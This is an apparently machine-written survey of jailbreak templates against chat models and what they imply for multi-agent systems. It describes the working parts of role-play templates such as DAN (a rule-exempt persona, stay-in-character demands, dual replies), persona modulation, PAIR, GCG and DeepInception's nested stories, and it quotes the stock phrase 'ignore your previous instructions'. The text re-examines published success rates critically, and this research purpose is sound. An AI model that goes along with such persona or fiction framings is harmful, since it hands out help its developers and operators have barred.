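# Jailbreak templates on single language models and what they tell us about attacks on multi-agent systems

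## Refusals, jailbreak templates and multi-agent systems

A jailbreak template is a reusable piece of text that gets a safety-trained language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The attacker inserts a harmful request into a slot in the text. Many of the best-known templates use fiction. Some ask the model to speak as a character who has no rules. Others, such as DeepInception, ask for a story whose characters make up further stories, and place the request in the inner ones. Researchers developed these templates on single chat models and have since applied them to systems in which several models exchange messages. When such a system produces something harmful, the cause may be the way the models work together, or any one of them might have produced the same thing alone.

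### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then train it further on conversations to turn it into a chat assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The model writes only the "assistant" messages. "User" messages come from the person typing, "tool" messages contain the output of any program the model has called, and "system" or "developer" messages contain instructions from OpenAI or from whoever built the application.

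The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that the operator of a service gives the model before the conversation begins. (OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and calls the operator's "developer" messages, but research papers mostly use "system prompt" for both.) Users typically do not see it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt tells the model not to discuss current weather, probably so that no customer takes a remark about rain as advice on flight delays. The model should follow that instruction even though the airline gives no reason, much as a new employee would.

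OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. A small set of fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, ranks highest, and neither operators nor users can lift them. OpenAI's system-level instructions rank next, followed by the operator's, the user's, and then defaults of tone and style. Quoted text and tool output have no authority. A system prompt that orders the model to help with a weapon should therefore fail, at least in principle.

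Training has to put these rules into the model, and for years the usual method was to teach it to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, describes this method and its weakness. Refusal training treats each request as either safe or unsafe, and teaches the model to comply fully with safe requests and decline unsafe ones, classically with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The weakness is that the decision depends on what the wording suggests about the user's intent. The team gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same hazardous technical details. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly more explicit.

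OpenAI's newer method, which the company used for GPT-5, grades the reply rather than the request. It has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the written safety policy and produces an answer; a judge model discards the unsafe answers, and the developers then train on the remaining ones with the policy text removed from the prompt. This teaches the model to apply the policy without having it in front of it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces replies and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Yuan and colleagues compute the reward as

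r = h × s,

where h is the helpfulness of the reply and s its compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. A reply that seriously breaks the policy has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low h, so it earns little. The best available reply to a harmful request is then a refusal with a short reason and a safer alternative, and for borderline requests it is general information without the operational detail. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in this direction, away from bare refusals and towards explanations and alternatives.

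To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of the training and graded them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic. The new method made replies safer when a request had both innocent and harmful uses, and left them about as safe on openly malicious requests. This is relevant to jailbreak templates because a fictional frame makes the purpose of a request harder to judge.

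OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why the company's models fall short of the Spec. Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Jailbreaks exploit both the situations that training missed and the behavior that was right for the wrong reasons.

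### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a safety-trained model give help its developers trained it to refuse. In *prompt injection*, an attacker gets their own instructions into the text an application feeds to its model, and the model follows them instead of the operator's or the user's. People often use the two terms interchangeably, though they mean different things. The injected instructions are usually hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. A user who types "ignore your previous instructions" is attempting the direct form.

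*SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection attacks, distinguishes jailbreaks from injections most clearly. It defines a jailbreak by its goal of getting forbidden content and its target, the model's own safety training. It defines an injection by its method, overriding a trusted instruction. Forcing a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the shop's rules. When someone sends the "grandma" exploit, a well-known role-play, to a model with no system prompt, there is no instruction to override, so the attack is a jailbreak only. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of misuse by a legitimate user. A direct injection conflicts with the developer's constraints, while a jailbreak asks for something the model may not provide in any context.

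A single message can carry both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as successive steps of an attack, in which the injection puts the attacker's text in front of the model and the jailbreak then removes the restriction that would have stopped the model from acting on it.

The definition of a jailbreak affects which attacks on multi-agent systems count as one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the main user of the system. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also assumes that the jailbreaker is typically the user. But in a group of models, a jailbreak text may reach one model inside a message from another, and NIST's definition, read strictly, would exclude that case. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of jailbreaks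 against agents, use a definition that is more useful for multi-agent systems because it separates the route of an attack from its objective. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy and produces something prohibited, regardless of its route.

### Templates and the alternatives

A *template* is a fixed text with a slot for the request, which an attacker can reuse across many requests and often across models. NIST calls an attack universal if it works on many requests, and transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. A good template is both, and it takes no effort to apply once written. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts prompt-based jailbreaks into seven families, based partly on attacks collected in a red-teaming challenge (an exercise in which people try to break a model on purpose). One family uses role-play and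 fictional scenarios. Others rely on persuasion, for example, or on encoding the request so that its wording looks harmless.

Jailbreak templates are often compared with two other ways of producing a jailbreak. In the first, the request is worded anew each time, usually by a second language model. In PAIR, a widely used method of this type, the attacking model generates a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. TAP does the same along several branches at once and prunes the poor ones. In the second, a search algorithm chooses the characters. GCG, the standard example, uses the target model's gradients (a measure of how each small change to the input would shift the output) to build a string that makes an agreeable opening such as "Sure" more likely. The string usually looks like gibberish. AutoDAN falls somewhere between these approaches because it runs a genetic search but keeps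 the text readable.

GCG needs *white-box* access, which means the attacker can see the model's internals, such as its parameters and gradients. The strings it produces sometimes transfer to closed models. A template needs only *black-box* access, which means the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, so anyone with a chat window can try it.

The fixed wording is also a weakness, because a developer who has seen a template can filter it or train against it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that any particular jailbreak loses effect as vendors update their models, even though the underlying vulnerability remains. A template's success rate therefore means little without the model's name and version.

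That rate, the *attack success rate*, is the share of harmful requests for which a specified judge counts the reply as a successful jailbreak. Some experiments report a *harmfulness score* as well or instead. This is a grade, usually from 1 to 5, that a judge model gives to one reply, with higher grades for more harmful replies. Both numbers depend a good deal on the judge. Mia and colleagues, for instance, count a reply as a success if it contains actionable instructions, code or specific methods, and as a failure if it refuses, redirects or discusses the topic without giving usable help.

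Their experiments also show why researchers report results for the *direct request*, the harmful request with no template around it. Mia and colleagues got harmful help on 3.67% and 2.51% of the 200 harmful prompts in the test set XSTest, with no added defence and with each of two small models in turn writing the final response. When they ran nine jailbreak methods against an undefended agent, the average success rate was 34%, and AutoDAN reached 76%. The second experiment used 50 requests from a different collection, AdvBench, so part of the gap could come from the requests. The gap is still wide, and testing only direct requests would have missed it.

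### What a multi-agent system is

An *agent* is a language model that has a role, and often tools or memory, and acts over several steps. To use a tool, the model outputs a request, such as a web search. The surrounding program runs the search, appends the result to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again. This repeats until the model ends its turn. A *multi-agent system* is several agents that exchange messages to produce one result.

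Suppose a town library wants advice on whether to open on Sundays. A developer sets up three agents. One argues for the visitors, one argues from the budget, and one checks the other two for mistakes. All three can run on the same model and differ only in their system prompts. The program calls the model with the visitors' advocate's system prompt and the library's question, and saves the reply in a shared message history. It then does the same for the budget agent and the checker, using each agent's own system prompt and including the history so far. After two rounds, or six calls, the program makes a seventh call with the system prompt of an evaluator, which reads the whole history and writes the answer that the librarian will see. This arrangement is a *multi-agent debate*. In another common design, a lead agent, the orchestrator, hands out tasks to subagents and collects their results.

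From the second call onwards, each agent reads text that another agent wrote. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat this text according to the writer's role. A subagent should treat an orchestrator's instructions as those of an operator or user, while the orchestrator should treat the subagent's output as information and not as commands to follow. A model may not keep to these roles. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, point out that a standard model receives all its input as one stream of text and has no built-in way to verify which parts came from a privileged source. Harm can also occur without reaching the final response. The budget agent might write something dangerous that the evaluator leaves out, so the librarian sees a safe answer although the dangerous text remains in the history. Mia and colleagues therefore distinguish jailbreaks of the final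 response from unsafe behaviour in a component.

The subject here is groups of models as targets, but groups also appear in this literature as attackers. PAIR and TAP use an attacker model against a target, typically a single chat model, and a judge model to rate the replies. Their results measure how effective the attacking side is, not how well a group withstands attack. Mia and colleagues' examples of attacks on groups include one on multi-agent debate, in which repeated rounds amplify the harm, and Agent Smith, a jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent. Some work uses groups as both attackers and targets. Evil Geniuses, a framework by Tian and colleagues (2023), generates malicious roles through a simulated contest between attacking and defending models, then uses those roles against a cooperating group.

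### Why the single model comes first

The three agents in the library example are one model with three system prompts. If a template gets harmful text out of that model in an ordinary chat, it may well get the same text out of the visitors' advocate, and the debate will have contributed nothing to the attack. Xu and colleagues write that agent systems inherit the existing threats of their language models and may amplify them. They add that safe individual agents do not guarantee a safe group, because new risks can arise from the interaction. Both claims can be true, but a success rate measured only on the group cannot show whether a given attack succeeded through an inherited threat or a new risk from the interaction.

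To tell whether an attack succeeds because of the multi-agent system or the underlying model, an experimenter needs a *single-model baseline*, which is the same attack with the same requests on one model alone. Suppose a template succeeds on 65% of requests against a debate. If it succeeds on 60% against the single model, the model alone accounts for nearly all of the result. If it succeeds on only 20%, the 45-point difference needs an explanation.

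A group of agents may produce harmful output more often than a single agent simply because it makes more calls to the model, and each call is another chance to fail. This can happen even if no agent influences another. Suppose each agent independently gives harmful help with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and with five agents it is about 67%. Agents that share a model will tend to fail on the same requests, which pulls these figures back towards 20%, but the chance still rises with the number of agents. Xu and colleagues report that the rate of harmful behaviour in Tian and colleagues' experiments rose significantly with the number of agents. Repeated chances alone would produce such a rise if one misbehaving agent is enough to count as a success.

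Starting with single models is practical because far more evidence exists about them than about multi-agent systems. Xu and colleagues rate defences centred on the model as well established and work on the risks of interaction between agents as largely exploratory. Mia and colleagues stress that current models resist plain harmful requests better than the models on which researchers first tested many jailbreaks, and they argue that a defence deserves credit only for what it adds to the model's own resistance. The same rule applies to a group of agents that looks safe. A debate can score lower than the single model because an evaluator drops the harmful passages its agents write, but a low score may equally mean that the underlying model had already learned to refuse the template.

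## Role-play and persona templates

The best-known role-play template is DAN ("do anything now"), in which the user tells ChatGPT to speak as a character of that name who has no restrictions. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the earliest copy in their collection to a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants began to appear on other forums and on Discord about a month later.

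### The parts of a template

DAN and its relatives differ a good deal in wording, but most of them have the same working parts.

A role-play template gives the model a character to play. In DAN, the character is an unrestricted version of ChatGPT; other templates use a film villain or a military analyst. The character is meant to change the model's task from answering the user to portraying someone who answers.

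A claim that the usual rules do not apply to the character is meant to remove the model's reason to refuse. OpenAI's published ranking of instructions gives users no authority to grant such an exemption, so the claim should work only where training has failed to teach the model that ranking.

The template includes an instruction to stay in character because a model that has answered one question in role may still refuse the next. It also includes a warning that the user will point out any break in character. Some versions of DAN add a game in which the character loses points for each refusal.

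Many templates also specify the format of the answer. Some require the reply to begin with the character's name. Others require two replies, one from the ordinary assistant and one from a character who contradicts it, so the model can refuse in the first and still answer in the second. The last part of the template is the slot, where the attacker pastes the request, usually unaltered.

Most research tests such templates whole and does not show how much each part contributes. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four templates with professional settings, such as a military intelligence task and a red-team exercise, and divided each into a persona, a scenario around the request, and a suffix containing the task, the rules and the output format. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B,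 Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B), with requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard collection.

With no persona present, adding the suffix to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points on average, and adding the scenario to the suffix raised it by 38.4. Once both were in place, adding the persona raised it by only another 12.4 points. This small effect may not carry over to DAN, because the personas in the experiment were respectable professionals, whereas DAN's persona is defined by its exemption from the rules. The suffix also combines several of the parts described above, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its effect came from demanding a certain format and how much from forbidding refusals.

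### Community templates in 2023

The first large measurements date from 2023. Developers have long since replaced the models tested, but these measurements are still the best record of the jailbreak prompts people wrote and how well they worked at the time.

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that users had shared on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept revising and reposting their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Longer jailbreaks did not reliably succeed more often.

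The team then grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 families. Nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts each, and these lasted 42 days on average. The larger families lasted 208 days. The family that contained the original DAN ran for 276 days, until October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suspect that it died out because OpenAI kept patching against it. A later family combined a pretend developer mode with false statements about what the model could know and an order to invent an answer if it had none. When the team mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to harmless requests for role-playing games, so a filter that blocks role-play in general would also block a lot of legitimate use.

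To measure how often the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest families, 55 in all. They combined these with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited and asked each combination five times. They counted a reply as a success if it answered the question, and as a failure if it refused or only discussed the topic. The table gives their results for the six models.

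| Model (all 2023) | Direct request | Average of 55 templates | Best template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (March version) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (March version) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly-7B | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The direct requests succeeded surprisingly often, mainly because the 13 areas included topics like financial advice and political lobbying, which OpenAI's policy prohibited but the models rarely refused. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without a template, and using one lowered this to 90%. In the six areas where GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 15% of direct questions, such as fraud and malware, the templates raised average success from about 9% to about 60%, a much larger effect than the 27 points in the table. The last column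 also needs care, because it reports the best of 55 templates, and an attacker would not have known in advance which one that was.

How long a template kept working depended on OpenAI's updates. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November 2023 version, while the rate for direct requests did not change. The November model refused many of the old templates even when the question inserted into them was a simple sum, so it seems that OpenAI had trained the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognise the templates themselves. This protection was easy to weaken, as adding typing errors to 10% of the words raised the best template's success rate from 48% to 86%.

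A few months earlier, in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) had asked which kinds of template work best. They took 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat and sorted them into three types. "Pretending" changes the setting of the conversation but still asks the same question. "Attention shifting" replaces the question with another task, such as translating a text or predicting what a program would print. "Privilege escalation" claims a special mode with no restrictions. A prompt could belong to more than one type, and 97% involved pretending. The team tried every prompt with each of 40 questions, five times on GPT-3.5-Turbo and five times on GPT-4, and judged the 31,200 replies by hand.

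Prompts that simulated a jailbreak or claimed to speak for a superior model succeeded most often, about 93% of the time. Character role-play succeeded 87% of the time. Prompts built around a program had the lowest rate, 69%, often because ChatGPT explained the code instead of answering the question. The ranking is less firm than it looks because the paper includes 70 role-play prompts but only two that simulate a jailbreak.

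These percentages are inflated for the same reason as those of Shen and colleagues. Neither model refused questions on two of the eight topics, political campaigning and government decisions. Without those topics, the counts give success rates of 83% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 66% for GPT-4. (Over all eight topics, the rates are 87.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 74.6% for GPT-4, but the text of the paper gives 87.2% as GPT-4's rate.) The templates still clearly made a difference. On fraud, privacy, illegal activity and adult content, GPT-4 answered 6 of 100 direct questions and 71% of those inside a template.

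Liu and colleagues also compared four versions of DAN from February and March 2023. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196, version 8.6 in 197, and version 9.0 in all 200. Fifty of each version's attempts were on the two unprotected topics, so version 5.0 succeeded in only 43 of the 150 attempts on protected topics. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAI's bans on older versions, which forced users to write new ones. But the later prompts may just have been better written, and a single round of tests cannot separate the two explanations.

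### Personas that models write

Writing a good template by hand took time, and researchers soon looked for ways to automate it. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people of varied expertise wrote jailbreak prompts, then built a prototype generator from the findings. Other researchers used a language model for the whole task from the start.

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, replaced DAN's all-purpose character with personas tailored to the harmful content the attacker wants. In their method, *persona modulation*, the attacker chooses a type of harmful content, such as disinformation, and writes a question about it. The attacker then thinks of a persona who would gladly give a harmful answer, such as an aggressive propagandist, and writes a prompt that gets the target model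 to adopt that persona. This took the team one to four hours by hand. In the automated version, the attacker only chose the type of content, and GPT-4 did the rest in seconds.

The team tested 43 harmful categories, with five personas per category, three prompts per persona and three replies per prompt. With the personas, the rate of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.5% on GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), from 0.23% to 35.9% on Vicuna-33B and from 1.4% to 61.0% on Claude 2. GPT-4 wrote all the prompts, so the higher rates on the other two models show that the personas transferred. GPT-4 also judged the replies, and it missed about a third of those that human readers labelled harmful, so the true rates were probably higher.

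Shah and colleagues describe the result for GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase. This is weaker evidence of broken refusals than it seems, because several of the published questions are innocent on their face. One is about how someone might spread their perspective widely, and another is about the roles of men and women in society. An ordinary answer to such a question counts as harmless, just as a refusal does. The very low starting rate may therefore reflect many ordinary answers, with the persona supplying the harm. The attack worked best on xenophobia (96% across the three models), disinformation (83%) and sexism (81%), all areas where a character's opinions are themselves the harmful content.

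Two years later, *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) evolved personas with a genetic algorithm. The researchers started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, with names and background removed. In each round, a language model merged five pairs of descriptions and rewrote, lengthened or shortened five others. The program then tested the ten new texts on 200 harmful prompts and kept the 35 texts in the pool that led to the fewest refusals. Forty rounds took four and a half hours. The final texts do not mention any harmful request, so an attacker can put them in front of almost any request.

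On GPT-4o, the evolved persona cut refusals of AdvBench requests from 99.2% to 0.8%, but harmful replies rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%. Most of the other replies deflected the question or contained nothing dangerous. On a second collection, TrustLLM, which already contains jailbreak prompts, refusals fell from 90.9% to 2.2%, while harmful replies rose from 25.7% to 33.5%. Counting every non-refusal as a success would put the attack's success rate above 97% on both collections.

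The persona became useful when combined with other methods. PAP, which rewrites a request persuasively, got harmful replies to 54.6% of the AdvBench requests by itself and 71.2% with the persona added. Zhang and colleagues think the persona weakens refusal and the other attack then elicits the harmful reply. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), a study of two small models, is consistent with this. It found that a persona can stop the model from expressing a refusal rather than from forming one. But adding the persona to GPTFuzzer, a method that varies existing templates, slightly reduced the rate of harmful replies from GPT-4o on TrustLLM, from 43.1% to 40.7%.

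Zhang and colleagues also tried selecting the personas by harmful replies instead of refusals. On GPT-4o-mini, the resulting persona was stronger, with 45.1% harmful replies on TrustLLM compared with 28.8%, but adding it to PAP no longer helped.

Personas transferred to some models much better than to others. One evolved on GPT-4o-mini cut the AdvBench refusal rate to 1.5% on GPT-4o and 24.6% on Qwen2.5-14B, but only to 87.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a short reminder about right and wrong to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's AdvBench refusal rate to 48.5%, but had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini. The persona's position also mattered. GPT-4o-mini refused 47.5% of AdvBench requests when the most effective of the 35 original characters was in the system prompt, 62.7% when it was at the start of the user's message, and 84.8% when it was at the end. The system prompt is also where developers normally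 give an agent its role.

### Methods that search for a template

PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN all produce readable jailbreaks automatically, but they differ in what they start with. GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN start with existing jailbreak templates, then combine and modify them over many rounds, keeping the versions that work.

PAIR and its branching variant TAP need no stock of templates, because an attacker model writes and revises every prompt. Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), and *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) traces PAIR's inspiration to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information. The attacker model tends to arrive at familiar devices such as the fictional frame. Zhang and colleagues describe PAIR as building virtual scenarios in which the harmful intent looks innocent.

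PAIR improved on GCG, which searches for strings of characters, mainly by needing fewer queries. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the PAIR work as a chapter, reports that PAIR found jailbreaks within about twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement. In 2023, PAIR worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Gemini Pro but struggled with Llama 2 and with Claude 1 and 2. Persona modulation, however, did best on Claude 2. The two experiments used different requests and judges, so they don't show that personas beat search, but their results are a reason not to call a model robust after testing one method.

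PAP differs from all of these because it changes the request itself, not just the text around it. A language model rewrites each request as a persuasive appeal, so there is no fixed template to reuse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, PAP got harmful replies to 54.6% of AdvBench requests, compared with 10.4% for GPTFuzzer's recycled templates and 3.7% for the direct requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPTFuzzer, since the team counted only the target's first reply and allowed no further attempts based on it. Even so, GPTFuzzer's low rate is consistent with how the 2023 templates performed on later versions of GPT-3.5.

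These methods often overlap. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) remark in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* that many supposedly new jailbreaks are rediscoveries of known techniques. A multi-agent attack with a new name may therefore contain a role-play template that someone has already measured on a single model.

### A readable request in a new frame

Apart from PAP's rewriting, these attacks mostly leave the request in plain view. A person who reads the whole message can see what the attacker wants, as can a filter, which is not true of a request in cipher or a string of gibberish. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the harmful request word for word the same and changed only its surroundings. Refusal rates of 41% to 99%, depending on the model and the set of requests, fell to between 0% and 10%. (On three of the four models this comparison also removed a one-line system message, so the template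 may not account for the whole drop. On the fourth, Gemma, which had no system message in either condition, refusals fell sharply too.)

Persona modulation fits the description a little loosely, because the question is often mild and the harm comes from the character. The question is still readable, however, and the attacker still gets a different answer by changing who is supposed to give it. Because the frame is separate from the request, an experimenter can remove it and send the same words alone, so the direct request is a natural control for every attack of this kind. DeepInception also keeps the request readable, but its frame is a set of nested stories.

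## Nested fiction: how DeepInception works and what it achieved

DeepInception makes the harmful request a goal of the characters in nested stories. The attack takes a single message and, unlike PAIR and PAP, needs no second model to write it. Li, Zhou and colleagues introduced the template in *DeepInception*, which they posted in November 2023 and last revised in November 2024. They also presented it as a poster at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

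### The Milgram analogy

The idea for DeepInception came from Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. Participants played the role of teacher in what they believed was a study of learning and memory. An experimenter told them to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. According to Li and colleagues, 65% of the participants were willing to give shocks that could have been dangerous.

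In the analogy, the attacker is the experimenter, the target model is the teacher, and the story it writes is the learner. Li and colleagues take two conditions for obedience from the experiment. The participant must be able to understand and carry out instructions, and must lose the sense of being responsible for the result. Li and colleagues call this loss "self-loss". Chat models meet the first condition because they follow instructions and play characters well. The story is meant to bring about the second, which is why they describe the attack as hypnotising the model.

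The analogy with Milgram's experiment is loose. The only authority in DeepInception is the user, who has no more authority than when sending the direct request that the model refuses. Milgram's participants also thought the shocks were real, whereas the template presents everything as fiction. Li and colleagues stress that the experimenter persuaded participants rather than commanding them, but they also write that participants gave the shocks because an authority told them to. They add that their results do not imply that a model has autonomy or moral judgement. The analogy explains where the template came from, but the experiments do not test whether it explains why the template works.

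### Direct, indirect and nested instructions

A direct instruction states the request outright. An indirect instruction keeps the goal but changes the form, for example by asking for a story in which someone pursues it. A nested instruction repeats the change by putting stories inside the story, as in a novel about a lighthouse keeper who writes a play in which a sailor tells a tale. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 explained how to commit insider trading once the question was part of a fiction.

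Li and colleagues describe three adjustable parts of the template. The *scene* is the kind of fiction, such as a film or a science-fiction story, and they suspect that a scene suited to the request gives better results. The *characters* each contribute to the goal. The *layers* set how many stories are nested inside one another. They hypothesize that the harmful information is scattered among many characters at several depths, so no single passage triggers the model's safety training.

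The prompt also gives the characters a good cause as a pretext and ends with instructions about what the model should produce from the story. The experiments on the three adjustable parts do not isolate the effects of the pretext or the closing instructions.

### The probability argument

Li and colleagues express the idea as an equation. Let X be the harmful request and H the harmful content that the attacker wants. A well-trained model gives H a low probability when it receives X alone. The attacker adds the fictional frame X′, and the model writes story material H′ along with the harmful content. Then

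p(H, H′ | X, X′) = p(H | H′, X, X′) × p(H′ | X, X′).

The probability that the model writes both the story and the harmful content is the probability that it writes the story times the probability that it writes the harmful content given that story. If the model writes the story 90% of the time, and 30% of those stories contain the harmful content, it writes both 27% of the time.

The equation is the ordinary rule for the probability of two things together, so it holds whatever H′ is. The argument depends on the claim that the first factor on the right becomes large, however small the probability of H was without the story. That claim is plausible because a language model conditions each token on everything before it, including its own earlier words, so a model that has already written three layers of plotting may be likely to continue. Only an experiment can show that it does, and Li and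 colleagues score the whole reply, which doesn't isolate this effect. A low score could mean that the model declined to write the story or that it wrote a story with nothing harmful in it.

They also expect additional layers to strengthen the effect, since each adds a term to the product. But each term is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so another layer helps only if it raises the probability of the later content by a larger factor than its own term lowers the product.

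### What the percentages mean

The later version of the paper reports its main results as harmfulness percentages on requests from AdvBench. A GPT-4 judge graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the percentages are based on the average grade over all requests, so they are not attack success rates. A reply gets a 1 if the model refuses or changes the subject, a 2 if it gives warnings or general or theoretical information, and a 3 if it engages with the request without being glaringly inappropriate. A reply with clearly prohibited content gets a 4 if it falls short of what the user wanted and a 5 if it fulfils the request completely.

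The appendix defining this scale does not explain how an average grade becomes a percentage, but dividing by 5 fits the results. PAIR and CipherChat (an attack that writes the request in cipher) both scored exactly 20.0% on two Claude 3 models, Haiku and Sonnet. Refusals with grade 1 on every request would explain all four figures, since 1 divided by 5 is 20%. If this conversion is right, a model that refuses everything scores 20%.

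GPT-4's 41.6% is then an average grade of 2.08, so at most 27% of its replies can have received the top grade of 5 (complete success). The share of 5s is highest if every other reply was a full refusal, graded 1. If q is that share, the average is 1 + 4q, which gives q = (2.08 − 1) / 4 = 27%. The real share may be far lower, because GPT-4 could also have averaged 2.08 by answering nearly every request with a vague story graded 2.

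| Model | DeepInception, as reported | Average grade (1 to 5) | Largest possible share of 5s | PAIR, as reported | DeepInception in the earlier version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 69.6% | 3.48 | 62.0% | 26.0% | 37.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.2% | 3.56 | 64.0% | 49.2% | 48.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.8% | 2.14 | 28.5% | 18.8% | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 2.78 | 44.5% | 23.6% | 23.2% |
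| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 2.08 | 27.0% | 18.8% | 11.2% |

GPT-4o scored 46.4%, or an average grade of 2.32. DeepInception still leads PAIR after the correction, and its lead looks larger on GPT-4 and Llama-2 because PAIR achieved practically nothing there. PAIR's 18.8% is lower than any average of valid grades can be, perhaps because a few replies received no grade and counted as zero.

The correction matters most for low scores. Li and colleagues write that DeepInception remained effective against Claude's safeguards, based on scores of 39.6% for Claude 3 Haiku and 22.0% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet's score corresponds to an average grade of 1.10, so the attack could have fully succeeded in at most 2.5% of its replies. It worked to some extent on Haiku and hardly at all on Sonnet.

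On the full AdvBench collection, the template scored slightly higher than on the smaller set in the table for GPT-4 (45.5%), GPT-3.5 (60.2%) and Vicuna (73.4%), but lower for Llama-2 (38.5%) and Falcon (66.4%). Li and colleagues conclude that the template is even more harmful on the full collection, but their comparison uses a smaller-set score for Falcon of 37.6%, from the earlier version of the paper, which makes Falcon's score appear to rise.

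### The earlier "success rates"

In that earlier version, people graded each reply on a different scale, from 0 for no harmful content to 5 for severe harm. The web page for *DeepInception* calls the resulting percentages a "Jailbreak Success Rate", but they too were calculated from grades rather than by counting successful requests. GPT-4's 11.2% corresponds to an average grade of 0.56 out of 5.

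A refusal scored 0% on the earlier scale and 20% on the later one, so part of GPT-4's rise from 11.2% to 41.6% comes from the change of scale. Rescaling the later scores so that a refusal counts as 0% and a grade of 5 as 100% gives the same numbers as the table's column of largest possible shares. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still show large increases, from 11.2% to 27.0% and from 23.2% to 44.5%. Llama-2 falls from 36.4% to 28.5%, although its published scores rose.

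The rest of the difference could come from the judge, the definitions of the grades or the models. The later version uses a January 2024 release of GPT-3.5, which did not exist when the first version came out. The definitions also differ. Li and colleagues illustrate grade 2 of the earlier scale with a model that was asked for a message encouraging self-harm and instead wrote one urging the reader to keep going. That reply would have counted as 40% in the average for its request, although it did the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

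The switch to a GPT-4 judge is open to an objection that Li and colleagues made against PAIR, which also uses a model to score replies. They argued that a model that jailbreaks can fool may be a poor judge of jailbroken replies, and one of their examples is a reply from Falcon that merely repeated the request. They used the June 2023 release of GPT-4 as both the judge for their later results and one of the targets.

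### Reminders, filters and detectors

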